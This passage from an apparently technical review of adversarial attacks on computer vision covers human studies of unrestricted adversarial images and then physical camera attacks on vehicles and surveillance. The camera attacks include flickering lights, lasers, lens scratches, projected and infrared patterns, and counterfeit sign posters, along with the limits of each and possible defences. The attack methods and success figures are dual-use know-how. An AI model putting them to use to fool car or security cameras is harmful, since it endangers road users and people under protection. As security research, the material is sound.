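People and the scoring program ranked the entries differently. Among the top five teams, the one with the highest machine score in the first stage (87.8) came fourth in the final, while the one with the lowest (42.4) came second. Chen and colleagues credit the second-place result to the visual quality of the team's images. The comparison is loose because the photographs and target models changed between stages and teams could revise their methods.

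The scoring also shaped the attacks. The organisers included LPIPS to stop teams from submitting unrelated photographs found online. That made sense for a contest, but it excluded attackers who don't need a particular original. Three of the top five teams used l_infinity perturbations, with limits of up to 64/255. One of them tried several kinds of attack and chose this one for its higher machine score. The third-placed team included LPIPS in its attack's objective function.

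The human judges could not correct for this, because they compared each picture with its original too. Their marks don't show whether someone who saw only the altered picture would have accepted it. The final score also combined content with quality, so a picture got part of a point even if people could barely identify the object, whether or not a real attacker could have used it.

### Asking people

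Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out to test the claim that unrestricted attacks are imperceptible. Their definition starts from a photograph that has one correct label, which the model gets right. An attacker transforms it in a way that no l_p limit on the pixels describes. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. The label that most people would choose is the same before and after the change.
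2. The model gives a different label.
3. People's average rating of how modified the picture looks is within a tolerance Δ of their average rating for real pictures from the same source.

The study tested the third condition for six published attacks. Three change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and NCF recolour regions of it. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, a type of image generator. All six targeted an adversarially trained network, so that faint perturbations would rarely fool it.

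Fazlija and colleagues recruited people online and collected complete answers from 346 who had passed checks for colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

The researchers used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the data reject that assumption in both directions, at the 5% level. The researchers based the 0.2 on how much the average for real photographs varied between simulated groups of 50 participants. They didn't use an ordinary significance test because it is designed to detect a difference, and failing to find one doesn't show that the ratings are alike, since the sample may be too small.

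| Attack | Success against the model | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. AdvPP had the smallest gap, but it was still more than five times the tolerance, and AdvPP fooled the model on only 8% of the photographs. NCF fooled it on 92%, but people spotted its colouring most easily. In another study with 50 people, Fazlija and colleagues tested an unrestricted relative of the method that had won the 2021 competition. It had about the same average rating as AdvPP, also failed the equivalence test, and fooled the model on only 3.6% of the photographs.

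This is strong evidence that people notice these attacks when they are looking for them. It is weaker evidence about whether the pictures would pass as ordinary, because participants were told to look for editing, half of the pictures were altered, and greyscale pictures counted as modified. The black-and-white bedroom would therefore fail this test, although few people would find it suspicious in a newspaper. The attacks might also have succeeded with smaller changes against a less robust model.

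The study also did not check the first condition, because participants did not name what they saw. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Such an image might look real but show something different from the original.

Human studies cost about £215 per attack, which is too expensive to run inside a training loop, so the researchers also looked for cheaper alternatives. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from 2024, gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the altered pictures for four attacks, but to only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP. It was least reliable on AdvPP, which people also found hardest to spot.

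Automatic metrics did worse. A metric closely related to the competition's FID gave NCF, the most obvious attack, the best realism score of the six. The researchers also compared 15 metrics, including LPIPS, with the average human rating of each picture. TOPIQ, the best overall, had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv and at most 0.27 for any other attack, where 1 is perfect agreement.

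Some of this mismatch is expected, because the 15 metrics compare a picture with its original, while the participants judged it without the original. The human averages were also noisy, with fewer than two ratings per picture for NCF. But AdvPP's pictures had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation with the human averages was still only 0.10.

### Measuring movement towards another class

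Projected Displacement, the measure that *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* introduces, leaves human perception aside. It scores a change by how far it moves a picture towards examples with a different label. For a picture x and a training picture z from another class, let u be the direction from x to z, scaled to length 1. The score of a change δ is

PD(x, δ) = the maximum over all such z of max(δ · u, 0) / (½‖z − x‖₂).

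The product δ · u is how far the change moves the picture toward z. Dividing this by half the distance to z gives a picture moved halfway there a score of at least 1, the suggested limit. For ImageNet, the method uses 50 representative pictures from each of the other 999 classes.

A two-pixel example shows how this score differs from a norm. Suppose x is (0.2, 0.2) and the only picture from another class is (0.2, 1.0), at a distance of 0.8. Raising either pixel of x by 0.6 gives a change of l_infinity size 0.6, but the scores differ. Raising the second pixel scores 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which is over the limit. Raising the first scores 0, because it brings the picture no closer to the other class.

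The paper compared 150 types and strengths of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, to changes that replaced a picture with one from another class. Any l_infinity limit that excluded the replacements also excluded several of the harmless corruptions. Projected Displacement and DreamSim, a newer learned distance, could both exclude the replacements while keeping most of the corruptions. Unlike DreamSim, Projected Displacement needs no pretrained network or human similarity ratings, and its allowed changes form a convex set, which makes it easy to adapt PGD to the limit. However, it gave high scores to severe weather and digital effects, which the paper attributes to how much picture information they destroy.

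A variant of the standard measure counts only the pixels of the main object. In one example, a corruption confined to the background scored 1.4 on the standard measure and 0 on the variant, while damage to the object scored 0.68 on the standard measure and 1.78 on the variant.

The way we judge whether an altered picture keeps its content also affects robustness scores. Under an l_infinity limit of 16/255, the most robust ImageNet model in the comparison got 25% of attacked pictures right. When attacks also had to stay within a Projected Displacement limit, it got 32% right, and another model rose from 4% to 17%. Some of the gain may come from weaker attacks, because these were standard l_infinity attacks whose results were then pulled back inside the new limit. An attack designed for both limits from the start would probably fool the models more often.

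Projected Displacement does not use a neural network that an attacker could fool, but it has other weaknesses. It measures movement towards another class, so a change that erases an object without turning it into anything else may score low. It would also tend to reject an unrelated photograph of the same kind of object. If three pictures are all equally far apart, replacing one with another scores exactly 1 in the direction of the third, and the maximum score over almost 50,000 comparison pictures would probably be higher. Swapping one photograph of a rose hip for another would then count as a change of content, even though the label is the same. The measure therefore suits attackers who must start from a given picture, but not content-constrained ones.

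## How can light, lenses and image processing mislead a vision model?

Norms, learned distances and human ratings measure differences between finished images. An attacker who can't edit the finished image has to use the light, the lens or the camera's processing instead, and the limits on what they can change this way are often very different from a norm bound.

### From scene to model

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 42 security papers on self-driving car cameras and divided the path from scene to decision into four layers. The first is the physical world, meaning everything in view that gives off or reflects light.

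In the sensor layer, a lens focuses this light on a grid of light-sensitive elements. These measure brightness but not colour, so each sits behind a coloured filter. In the common Bayer pattern, every block of four elements has one red filter, one blue and two green. A circuit then turns the charge in each element into a number.

The data preparation layer contains the image signal processor (ISP), which turns the raw readings into a finished image. Each reading covers only one colour, so the ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring readings. It may then correct colours and brightness, remove noise, and shrink or compress the image. The application layer contains the vision model and software that sets the exposure for the next image.

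Kühr and colleagues sorted the published attacks into eight classes. The table puts each class in the layer where it mainly acts.

| Layer | Class of attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world | Dynamic physical patterns | Project an image onto an object |
| Physical world | Static physical patterns | Put a sticker on a sign |
| Physical world | Targeted light | Shine a laser into the lens |
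| Sensor | Invasive interference | Use sound to disturb a movable lens |
| Sensor | Rolling-shutter attacks | Flicker a light to make stripes |
| Data preparation | Image-processing attacks | Hide a picture that appears only after the ISP shrinks the image |
| Application | Digital distortion | Alter pixels in the vehicle's software |
| Application | Timing attacks | Delay the analysis of an image |

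Kühr and colleagues also gave each attack a risk score from 1 to 5 under ISO 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, by combining its likely impact and feasibility. Of the four attacks that scored 5, two projected images, one shone a laser at traffic lights, and one blinded the camera with infrared light. Attacks on the later layers can do more damage, but many require the attacker to break into the vehicle's computers first. Kühr and colleagues based the scores on published papers and did not repeat the attacks. The scores also depend on which attacks researchers have studied. They found only four attacks on the data preparation layer, and none that exploited the colour filters.

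### Stripes that only the camera records

Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the sensor's rows one after another, so each row records a slightly different moment. If a lamp flickers, some rows collect more of its light than others, and horizontal stripes appear in the picture. A person in the room sees a steady light if the flicker is fast enough.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, worked out how to choose a flicker that makes a classifier give a particular wrong label. Suppose the sensor starts to expose row y at time t_y and continues for t_e seconds. The background light has a constant brightness α. The attacker's lamp has a maximum brightness β, and f(t) is the fraction of that maximum, from 0 to 1, at time t. If l(x, y) describes how much light the scene reflects towards a pixel, and ρ is the sensor's gain, the pixel's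 value is

i(x, y) = ρ × l(x, y) × ∫ (α + β f(t)) dt, with t running from t_y to t_y + t_e.

The background light contributes α × t_e to the integral. For the lamp, let g(y) be the average of f(t) over the row's exposure, so that its contribution is β × t_e × g(y). This gives

i(x, y) = ρ l(x, y) t_e α + ρ l(x, y) t_e β g(y).

The first term is the picture the camera would take in background light alone, I_amb. The second is the picture it would take with only the lamp, at full brightness, multiplied by g(y). The attacker doesn't know when the camera will start its exposure, so the repeating light pattern may be out of step with the rows by some offset δ. The final image is therefore

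I = I_amb + I_sig · g(y + δ),

where I_sig is the lamp-only picture. The attacker controls only g, which has one value per row for each of the lamp's three colours. This allows coloured stripes across the full width of the picture, but not a patch on one object.

The exposure time also limits how sharp the stripes can be. The Samsung phone in the experiments has a row time of roughly 10 microseconds. An exposure of 1/750 of a second lasts 1,333 microseconds, so g averages the lamp's brightness over about 133 rows. Neighbouring rows share almost all of that time, so g can change by only about 1/133 from one row to the next, and a stripe needs about 133 rows to go from fully dark to fully lit. At 1/2000 of a second it needs 50 rows, and at 1/250 it needs 400, or 13% of the phone's 3,024-row images.

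The lamp's physical limits replace the norm bound. The lamp can't get darker than off or brighter than fully on, can usefully change only once per row time, and can produce only the colours that its LEDs can mix. Changes within those limits may be large. In simulations, Sayles and colleagues set the average pixel to 85 out of 255 in background light and 160 with the lamp fully on, so the stripes could shift it by up to 75 steps, more than nine times the usual limit of eight. The attack needed no norm bound to stay hidden, because people near the object can't see the flicker.

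People in the room can't see the attack, but anyone who looks at the photograph can see the stripes. The attack therefore suits systems whose images nobody reviews.

### Averaging over what the attacker can't control

A light pattern that works at one offset may fail at another, because the same stripes fall on different parts of the object. The attacker also can't be sure of the camera's angle or of how it will record the lamp's colours. Sayles and colleagues therefore looked for one pattern that works well on average:

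minimise, over f, the average of J(M(C(I)), k) over T, C and δ.

M is the classifier, k is the wrong label the attacker wants, and J is the loss for that label. T stands for changes in viewpoint and small changes in lighting, which alter I_amb and I_sig before the formula combines them. C stands for colour errors. In this technique, called expectation over transformation, the software draws a random viewpoint, colour error and offset at each step, simulates the resulting photograph, and uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the light pattern. Over many steps, it discards patterns that work only at one particular alignment.

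Averaging works only over a limited range of conditions. When Sayles and colleagues included widely varying background light, the search didn't settle on a usable pattern. They instead computed separate patterns for different light levels and exposure times. An attacker could switch between these on the spot, which isn't possible with a sticker.

In the physical test, two flickering LEDs lit a coffee mug. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from varying camera positions. At 1/750 it did so in 72% of 194 photographs, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. Without the flicker, the classifier recognised the mug every time.

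The 84% depends on favourable conditions. The attackers had full access to the classifier, knew the camera's timing and could photograph the mug in advance. Their choice of wrong label was also limited. For each object, they first ran a short attack with no particular target, then chose among the labels that the classifier had started to favour. Even among these labels, simulated success ranged from 99% for getting a mug classified as perfume to 35% for getting a rifle classified as binoculars.

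The attack also needs a short exposure and a lamp that is strong compared with the background light, a combination that is hard to get outside a laboratory. Cameras normally use short exposures in bright surroundings, where the lamp is weaker relative to the background, and longer ones in the dark, which smooth out the stripes. Sayles and colleagues suggest that an attacker might take over a smart bulb indoors to evade a home security camera, but whether this works would depend on the camera's automatic exposure setting.

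### Pointing a laser at the camera

A laser aimed straight into the lens can be bright enough to affect the image even in daylight. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) used one to attack rolling-shutter cameras without controlling the scene's lighting. They found that an outdoor surveillance camera used exposures of about 32 microseconds in sunshine and 200 under cloud, far shorter than those in the mug experiment.

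The number of rows that one laser pulse affects is roughly the exposure time plus the pulse length, divided by the row time. The surveillance camera had a row time of 18.5 microseconds, so with a 200-microsecond exposure, a 50-microsecond pulse would mark about 14 rows. More pulses per second produce more stripes. An attacker can estimate most of these values from the camera's data sheet and a light meter.

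The laser produced stripes in images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras tested, including a webcam, several home security cameras and an iPhone 7. But the attacker has no connection to the camera and can't tell which row it is exposing, so the stripes land at unpredictable heights. The attacker therefore can't hide one chosen pedestrian or force a particular label, and aims only to make an object detector, a model that finds and names the objects in a picture, miss as many objects as possible.

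Köhler and colleagues measured this by recording real stripe patterns and laying them over driving and surveillance videos. At 750 pulses per second and an exposure of 200 microseconds, a fast detector called SSD missed 82% of the objects it had previously found. Faster R-CNN, which is slower and more accurate, missed 51%. These figures are less reliable than the results from real cameras because the overlays can't reproduce everything a camera does under attack, such as changing its exposure in response to the laser. The attacker would also have to keep the beam on the lens, which is harder if the camera is moving.

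### Fooling one camera but not another

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, targeted the camera's processing, whereas the light attacks average over its effects. They looked for changes that would fool a classifier when one image signal processor (ISP) had processed the picture, but not when a different ISP had processed the same raw data.

PGD needs gradients, and a commercial ISP is a sealed chip that doesn't provide them. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate each ISP. The networks' output looked right, but their gradients were often too inaccurate for the attack. The researchers then trained them further on raw images altered by PGD, paired with the real ISP's output for those images, so the networks learned how the ISP responds to the kind of change the attack would make.

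For a raw image x, let f be the target ISP followed by the classifier, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the other ISPs followed by the same classifier. The attack solves

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first loss falls as the target camera becomes more confident in the wrong label t. The losses in the sum grow if any other camera's output moves away from what it was before the attack.

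The researchers displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor, photographed them and added the change to the raw files. When they attacked a Movidius Myriad 2 chip, 92% of the altered files produced the intended wrong label. Only 4% fooled the classifier when processed by an ARM Mali-C71 chip, and none did with either of two simple software ISPs. Without the extra losses in the objective, the attack on the Myriad also fooled the classifier 28% to 40% of the time with the other pipelines. The classifier had extra training on ISP output, so unfamiliar colours are unlikely to explain these results.

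The lens attack works the same way, except that the imitation network models every step from the monitor to the finished image. The attacker changes the picture on the monitor, and the camera photographs it. When two different lenses were used with the same ISP, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on the targeted lens and less than 10% on the other. Phan and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits differences in how much fine detail each lens lets through.

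Both attacks use a norm bound, but they apply it at an earlier stage. The ISP attack bounds the change in the raw data, and the lens attack bounds the change in the displayed picture at 0.08, or about 20/255. The later stages may weaken, strengthen or move the pattern. In one example, the Mali chip suppressed the change in dark areas where other ISPs kept it. A camera maker therefore can't use a robustness score for changes of 8/255 in the finished image to predict how the system would handle a small change in the raw data.

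The two results also differ in how realistic they are. Someone who can rewrite raw files already has access to the inside of the camera and may have easier options. The lens attack needs no such access, but the attacker controlled every pixel of the displayed scene.

### A scratch on the lens

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SLASH, in which someone cuts one or two fine lines into a camera's lens or protective cover. The attacker needs only a few minutes alone with the camera. The scratches have little effect until a bright, compact light shines on them, such as a headlight or sunlight reflecting off a car body. The scratches then scatter the light into a streak near its source. If the light comes from the car ahead, the streak appears on or near that car and moves with it.

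The main targets are models that estimate distance from a single picture. One picture doesn't determine distance, so these models rely on learned clues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. A streak can interfere with all of these.

The attacker can't draw the streak freely. SLASH describes each scratch as a straight line,

x cos α + y sin α = b,

where α sets the line's angle and b its distance from the centre of the lens or cover. Two scratches therefore give the attacker only four numbers to choose. An optical model works out where each line would fall in the picture and centres the streak on the point of the line closest to the light. The streak runs along the line. Its length depends on the lens and focus, because a scratch so close to the lens is badly out of focus.

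The scratches also have to work as the other car moves, so the optimisation scores each pair by the car's predicted distance, averaged over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames. The attacker wants this average to be as low or as high as possible. Gradients are unreliable here because parts of the streak cut off abruptly, so He and colleagues used a search method called CMA-ES. It tries 20 pairs, draws the next 20 from a range centred on the better-scoring ones, and continues for five rounds. The search requires a copy of a distance model to query, but not its parameters.

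He and colleagues first tested SLASH digitally, by drawing the predicted streaks on photographs from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The table gives the change in predicted distance, as a percentage of the true distance, for three distance models at night.

| Model | Random scratches | Scratches meant to bring the car nearer | Scratches meant to push it farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −8% | −29% | +9% |
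| md4all | −3% | −32% | +23% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6% | −9% | +36% |

For a car 20 metres away, the largest shifts would make it seem about 6.5 metres nearer or 7 metres farther. Each model was easier to shift in one direction than the other. In most cases, the optimised scratches had a much larger effect than random ones, so the geometry matters and ordinary wear would usually be less harmful.

The attacker has to cut the scratches before encountering any particular car. When He and colleagues tested them on new scenes and vehicles, with the car in a similar position, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect. Small cutting errors were tolerable, and an angle five degrees off still left at least 76% of the effect on MonoDepth2.

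The physical test used two cameras mounted one above the other, each behind a clear cover about a millimetre thick. One cover had hand-cut scratches. The researchers had no measured distances, so they used the clean camera's prediction as the reference. As a car approached in daylight, the strongest shift came at about 20 metres, where the model placed the car at roughly 26 metres when it used the scratched camera. At night, with the car's lights off, the same model's predictions differed by only 0.1% on average. The researchers did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where the glass is farther from the lens. This could matter a lot, because in their optical model, moving the scratch from 13 to 20 millimetres away from the lens's aperture shortened the streak by 35%.

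Someone who sees the streak in a picture will probably blame a dirty or worn lens, so SLASH produces a non-suspicious input even though the change is visible and would exceed a small norm limit.

### Projected and infrared patterns

A projector can put a detailed pattern on an object, but the pattern changes with the viewing angle, and passers-by can see it. Earlier projector attacks usually worked from one fixed camera position. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) built an attack that works from several positions.

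They began by projecting test patterns onto the object and photographing it from 18 positions. From these photographs, they built a three-dimensional model that predicts how the object would look from any angle under any projected pattern. The attack starts with plain grey light. At each step, software predicts the views from every camera position and passes them to several classifiers. If the attack is too weak in any view, or the change in colour is below a set threshold, the software makes the pattern more misleading. Otherwise, it makes the pattern less noticeable.

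Han and colleagues projected the finished patterns onto the object and photographed it from 20 random positions. They report higher success rates and less visible changes than earlier methods. The attack keeps a distance budget by limiting the difference between two predicted camera images, one under the pattern and one under grey light, but it measures that difference after the light has passed through the scene and the lens. Preparation is a bigger practical obstacle, because the attacker needs time with the object and a projector beforehand.

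Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red end of human vision, so passers-by can't see it, but camera sensors respond to it. Many cameras have a filter that blocks this light, but makers of car cameras often leave it out because it costs money and weakens night vision. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, exploited the missing filter with equipment costing less than $50. They printed a pattern of small squares on transparent film and placed it in front of an infrared torch pointing at a traffic sign.

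The printed squares block the infrared light, so the matching parts of the sign keep their normal colours. The rest of the sign reflects the infrared light, which the camera records mainly as extra red. Zimmer and colleagues modelled each colour channel c of the lit areas as

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c × VIS_r,

where VIS_c is that channel without the torch, VIS_r is the red channel, and ρ_c is a factor that they measured at different light levels. To choose the squares, the attack starts with a random set, replaces some of them at random, and keeps the new set if it brings the classifier closer to the wrong label. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its parameters. For use on real signs, it also averages over viewing angles of up to 35 degrees, brightness changes of up to 20%, small misalignments and motion blur.

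In simulations with German signs, the attack made the model classify speed limit signs as the highest limit, 120 km/h, up to 99.9% of the time. It made the model classify stop signs as speed limits less often, up to 76% of the time, perhaps because the two look so different. On real signs, Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100%, including from a moving car.

The torch has a fixed power, so its effect shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. For German stop signs, the attack's success rate fell to 15% or less in the brightest simulated conditions, at 5,000 lux. Köhler and colleagues report that clear midday light exceeds 30,000 lux. The attack is therefore a greater threat at dusk, at night or in shade than in full sun.

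### Defences in the camera

High-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging can reduce the effect of blinding a camera. One common version combines several exposures, so that a short exposure can supply detail where a bright light has saturated a longer one. Kühr and colleagues tested HDR with a real stop sign ten metres from a camera and a laser rangefinder aimed at the lens from just below the sign. Without the laser, an object detector found the sign with a score of 0.9996 out of 1. With the laser on, the detector missed the sign, but turning on HDR brought the score back to 0.99.

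Even with HDR, the detector still identified a building as a train under the laser, with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.99 without HDR. The test used one scene and one laser, so it shows that HDR can help, but not how often. HDR can also distort fast-moving objects because it combines exposures.

A global shutter exposes all rows at the same time, which prevents rolling-shutter stripes. In the formula for the flickering lamp, g then has the same value for every row, so the attacker can only brighten the whole scene. The one global-shutter camera that Köhler and colleagues tested showed no stripes. But a laser can still blind such a camera, global shutters cost more, and manufacturers would have to replace cameras already in use. Other researchers have proposed reading the rows in random order, which would break up the stripes.

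Software can instead try to recognise the stripes. Köhler and colleagues added a small classifier to the first layer of an object detector, which required almost no extra computation. Depending on the object detector, the classifier was right about 98.8% to 99.6% of the time on 3,560 test frames. The most accurate version raised nine false alarms. Even if every test frame had been clean, that would be one false alarm every 16 seconds at 25 frames per second, though a system could wait for several alarms in a row before responding. The test patterns came from the same camera as the training patterns, and none were designed to evade the classifier. The system also still needs a way to respond once it detects an attack.

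An infrared filter would block the attack on traffic signs but worsen the camera's vision in low light. Zimmer and colleagues instead propose a detector that divides the picture of a sign into regions and looks for traces of infrared patterns. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, was as high as 99%. The detector is specific to traffic signs, so a face-recognition camera would need a different one.

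Another possible defence is to process the same raw data with more than one ISP. This would expose the camera-specific attacks of Phan and colleagues, which are designed to leave the other ISPs' results unchanged. But an attacker who knew about the second ISP could change the objective to fool both. Phan and colleagues saw partial transfer between ISPs without the extra losses, which suggests that this may be feasible.

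Scratches are harder to deal with because they produce the same kind of flare as harmless damage. He et al. tested two programs that remove lens flare before the picture reaches md4all. At night, these reduced the +23% shift only to +21.5% and +19.6%. One of them also removed real headlights from the picture, and processing time per frame rose from about 15 milliseconds to 50 or more. General image enhancement was no more reliable. A common contrast adjustment reduced the +23% shift to +17% but worsened the −32% shift to −38%.

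Training md4all on images with random simulated scratches also failed to protect it once the attacker optimised new scratches against the retrained model. The shifts at night were −34% and +20%, about the same as before, and the model's error on clean night images rose from 14% to 20%.

A second camera doesn't necessarily help either. He and colleagues put a scratched cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. The camera's output then showed a solid surface about 2 metres away where the real one was 21 metres away. Other sensors, such as laser scanners, might reveal the error, depending on how much weight the vehicle gives to each sensor. The researchers argue that a reliable defence probably has to inspect the lens itself, but they haven't designed one.

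## Do physical attacks work on vehicles in use?

Researchers usually test physical attacks on vision models that they can run on their own computers. A production car uses a model that its maker keeps private, and other software processes the model's output before the car displays a warning or brakes. Some cars show the traffic signs they recognise on the dashboard, so a researcher can test these cars directly by putting up an altered sign, driving past it and watching the display.

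### Thirty combinations on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested four car models with stop signs and speed limit signs. They used only hiding attacks, which alter a real sign so that the car fails to register it. Because they had black-box access to the cars, they developed the altered signs on research models and relied on the attacks transferring to the makers' software. They drove at 5 mph on a rooftop and made three runs for each combination of car, sign and attack.

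Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked on all three runs, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, labelled C2. One used RP2, an early attack that puts black and white stickers on a sign, and the other used SIB. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Three runs are too few to measure an attack's reliability. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. The 28 failures together are much stronger evidence than any single failure, and they show that published attacks seldom work on these cars. An attacker who bought one of the cars and adjusted the pattern by trial and error might do better.

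### Why hiding a sign is hard

Part of the gap comes from what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. In three of the four cars, once the software had detected a sign, it kept the sign in memory until the car had passed it. A hiding attack on such a car fails if the software detects the sign even once, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

Suppose the car has n chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at them with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

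hiding: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

false sign: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of ten moments, hiding succeeds about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), and a false sign succeeds 99.9% of the time. A test that counts individual video frames would score both attacks at 50%.

An attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next, because consecutive frames share the same weather, the same print and nearly the same viewing angle. This correlation helps attacks that hide objects and hurts attacks that create false signs. In every row of the table, the attack succeeds at half of all moments on average.

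| How the ten moments are related | Hiding succeeds | False sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a 50% chance at each | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| A 90% chance at each moment on half of the drives, 10% on the other half | 17.4% | 82.6% |
| All ten succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% |

The average can also conceal a single weak spot. If a hiding attack has a 99% chance of working at each of nine independent moments but only a 5% chance at the tenth, perhaps because of glare at one angle, its average is 89.6%, yet it would hide the sign throughout fewer than 5% of drives.

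The slow driving may have made the sign harder to hide. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, compared with about 2 seconds at 30 mph, so the camera gets many more chances to detect it.

Wang and colleagues defined separate system-level scores for hiding attacks and false signs, and used them to rescore published attacks under white-box conditions. Memory of detected signs can't explain every failed attack on real cars. C1, the only car without this memory, resisted every attack, presumably because the patterns did not transfer to its model. C2 had the memory, yet two attacks still hid the stop sign from it for the whole approach.

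### Making a false sign appear

The same arithmetic suggests that false signs should work much better, and a newer test on two production vehicles supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma et al., 2025) describes DiffSign, an attack that produces a poster the car's software classifies as a traffic sign but most people do not.

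DiffSign starts with a text prompt for an image generator, such as "a stop sign with a ghost painted in place of the word 'STOP'". It then adjusts the generator's random starting values and its internal representation of the text to reduce a loss with two parts. The first grows with the square of how far a public object detector's confidence in "stop sign" falls below its threshold. The second grows as the picture departs from the unusual part of the prompt, here the ghost, which makes the generator less likely to add the word "STOP" back in. During the search, the attack also pastes the picture into street scenes so that the result works on different backgrounds.

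The researchers printed posters 60 centimetres square and drove each production car past them ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, the team moved the car away to clear any sign stored in its memory. On 97% of runs, the cars displayed a nonexistent 5 km/h speed limit or "children crossing" warning.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the cars, signs and attack all differed from those in the earlier study. DiffSign also transfers unusually well, succeeding 82.7% of the time on average in a digital comparison on eight research detectors. In the same comparison, SIB, which was used to create false stop signs, fooled the detector it was built on 98.6% of the time but each of the other seven at most 20.4% of the time. Ma and colleagues do not know why their attack transfers so well. Their road tests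 covered only two cars and two kinds of sign.

An attacker could also put up a counterfeit speed limit sign, or take down a stop sign they want vehicles to miss. DiffSign's advantage is that drivers may not notice anything wrong. Of 121 people asked whether pictures contained a real stop sign, 21% said yes for DiffSign's images and 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought DiffSign's images were likely to appear in daily life, so many people would find such a poster odd even if they didn't take it for a sign.

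### Which parts of the car took part in the test?

A test with a production car does not always test the car's own recognition software. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2025), Yuan, Han and colleagues marked traffic signs with transparent ink that glows under an ultraviolet lamp. They drove a Tesla Model Y towards the signs, but sent its dashcam video to a computer that ran research models. The test therefore had a realistic camera, viewing angle and motion, but did not involve Tesla's own recognition software.

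*ITPATCH* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in dim light of 200 lux, the ink hid signs from the YOLOv3 detector in 91.6% of frames. This fell to 69.2% at 1,000 lux and 31.5% at 3,000. False stop signs still fooled YOLOv3 in 89.6% of frames at 3,000 lux. If a car had ten independent chances to detect a sign and kept any detection in memory, these rates would mean the attack hid the sign on about 42% of drives at 200 lux and 2.5% at 1,000. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their outdoor tests mainly assess AI components and leave tests of the whole vehicle system to future work.

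They also found that the success rate of false signs against YOLOv3 fell from 98% with the car standing still to 83% at 15 km/h. Faster driving gives the car fewer chances to detect an object hidden by an attack, but it can also make the attack less effective in each frame.

Another recent attack, from *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), puts printed patterns around the edges of signs, where drivers are less likely to look. Its top success rate was 90%, again against research models. *Beyond Crash* (2026) adds physical driving on a small scale. A model car with a front camera follows another that carries a phone screen, and the patterns on the screen are meant to lead the following car to a place the attacker chooses. A research model on a server drives the following car. Unlike recorded video, this setup includes the effect of each steering decision on the next camera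 image, but the car doesn't run production software.

| Test | What it includes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *ITPATCH* | Real signs and a car's camera, with research models | Share of frames misread |
| *Beyond Crash* | A moving model car, with a research driving model | Where the car goes |
| Wang and colleagues; Ma and colleagues | Real signs and the car's own recognition software | Which sign the car displays |

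Even the tests in the last row recorded only what the car's display showed, so they don't establish that the car would brake for a false stop sign or fail to stop at a hidden one.

### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

In a self-driving car, a recognition error has to pass through several steps before it affects the car's movement. Tracking software links detections from successive frames into a path for each object, and prediction software estimates where the objects will go next. The planner then chooses a route and speed, and the controller turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

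Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced errors through these steps in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks and defences. For each attack, they drew a graph of the errors that lead from the sensor to a physical effect, with a condition on each link. The conditions concern how precisely the attacker can control the error, how many frames it lasts and how close it appears to the car. The graphs are based on expert judgement, so they show where an attack is likely to fail but not how likely it is to succeed.

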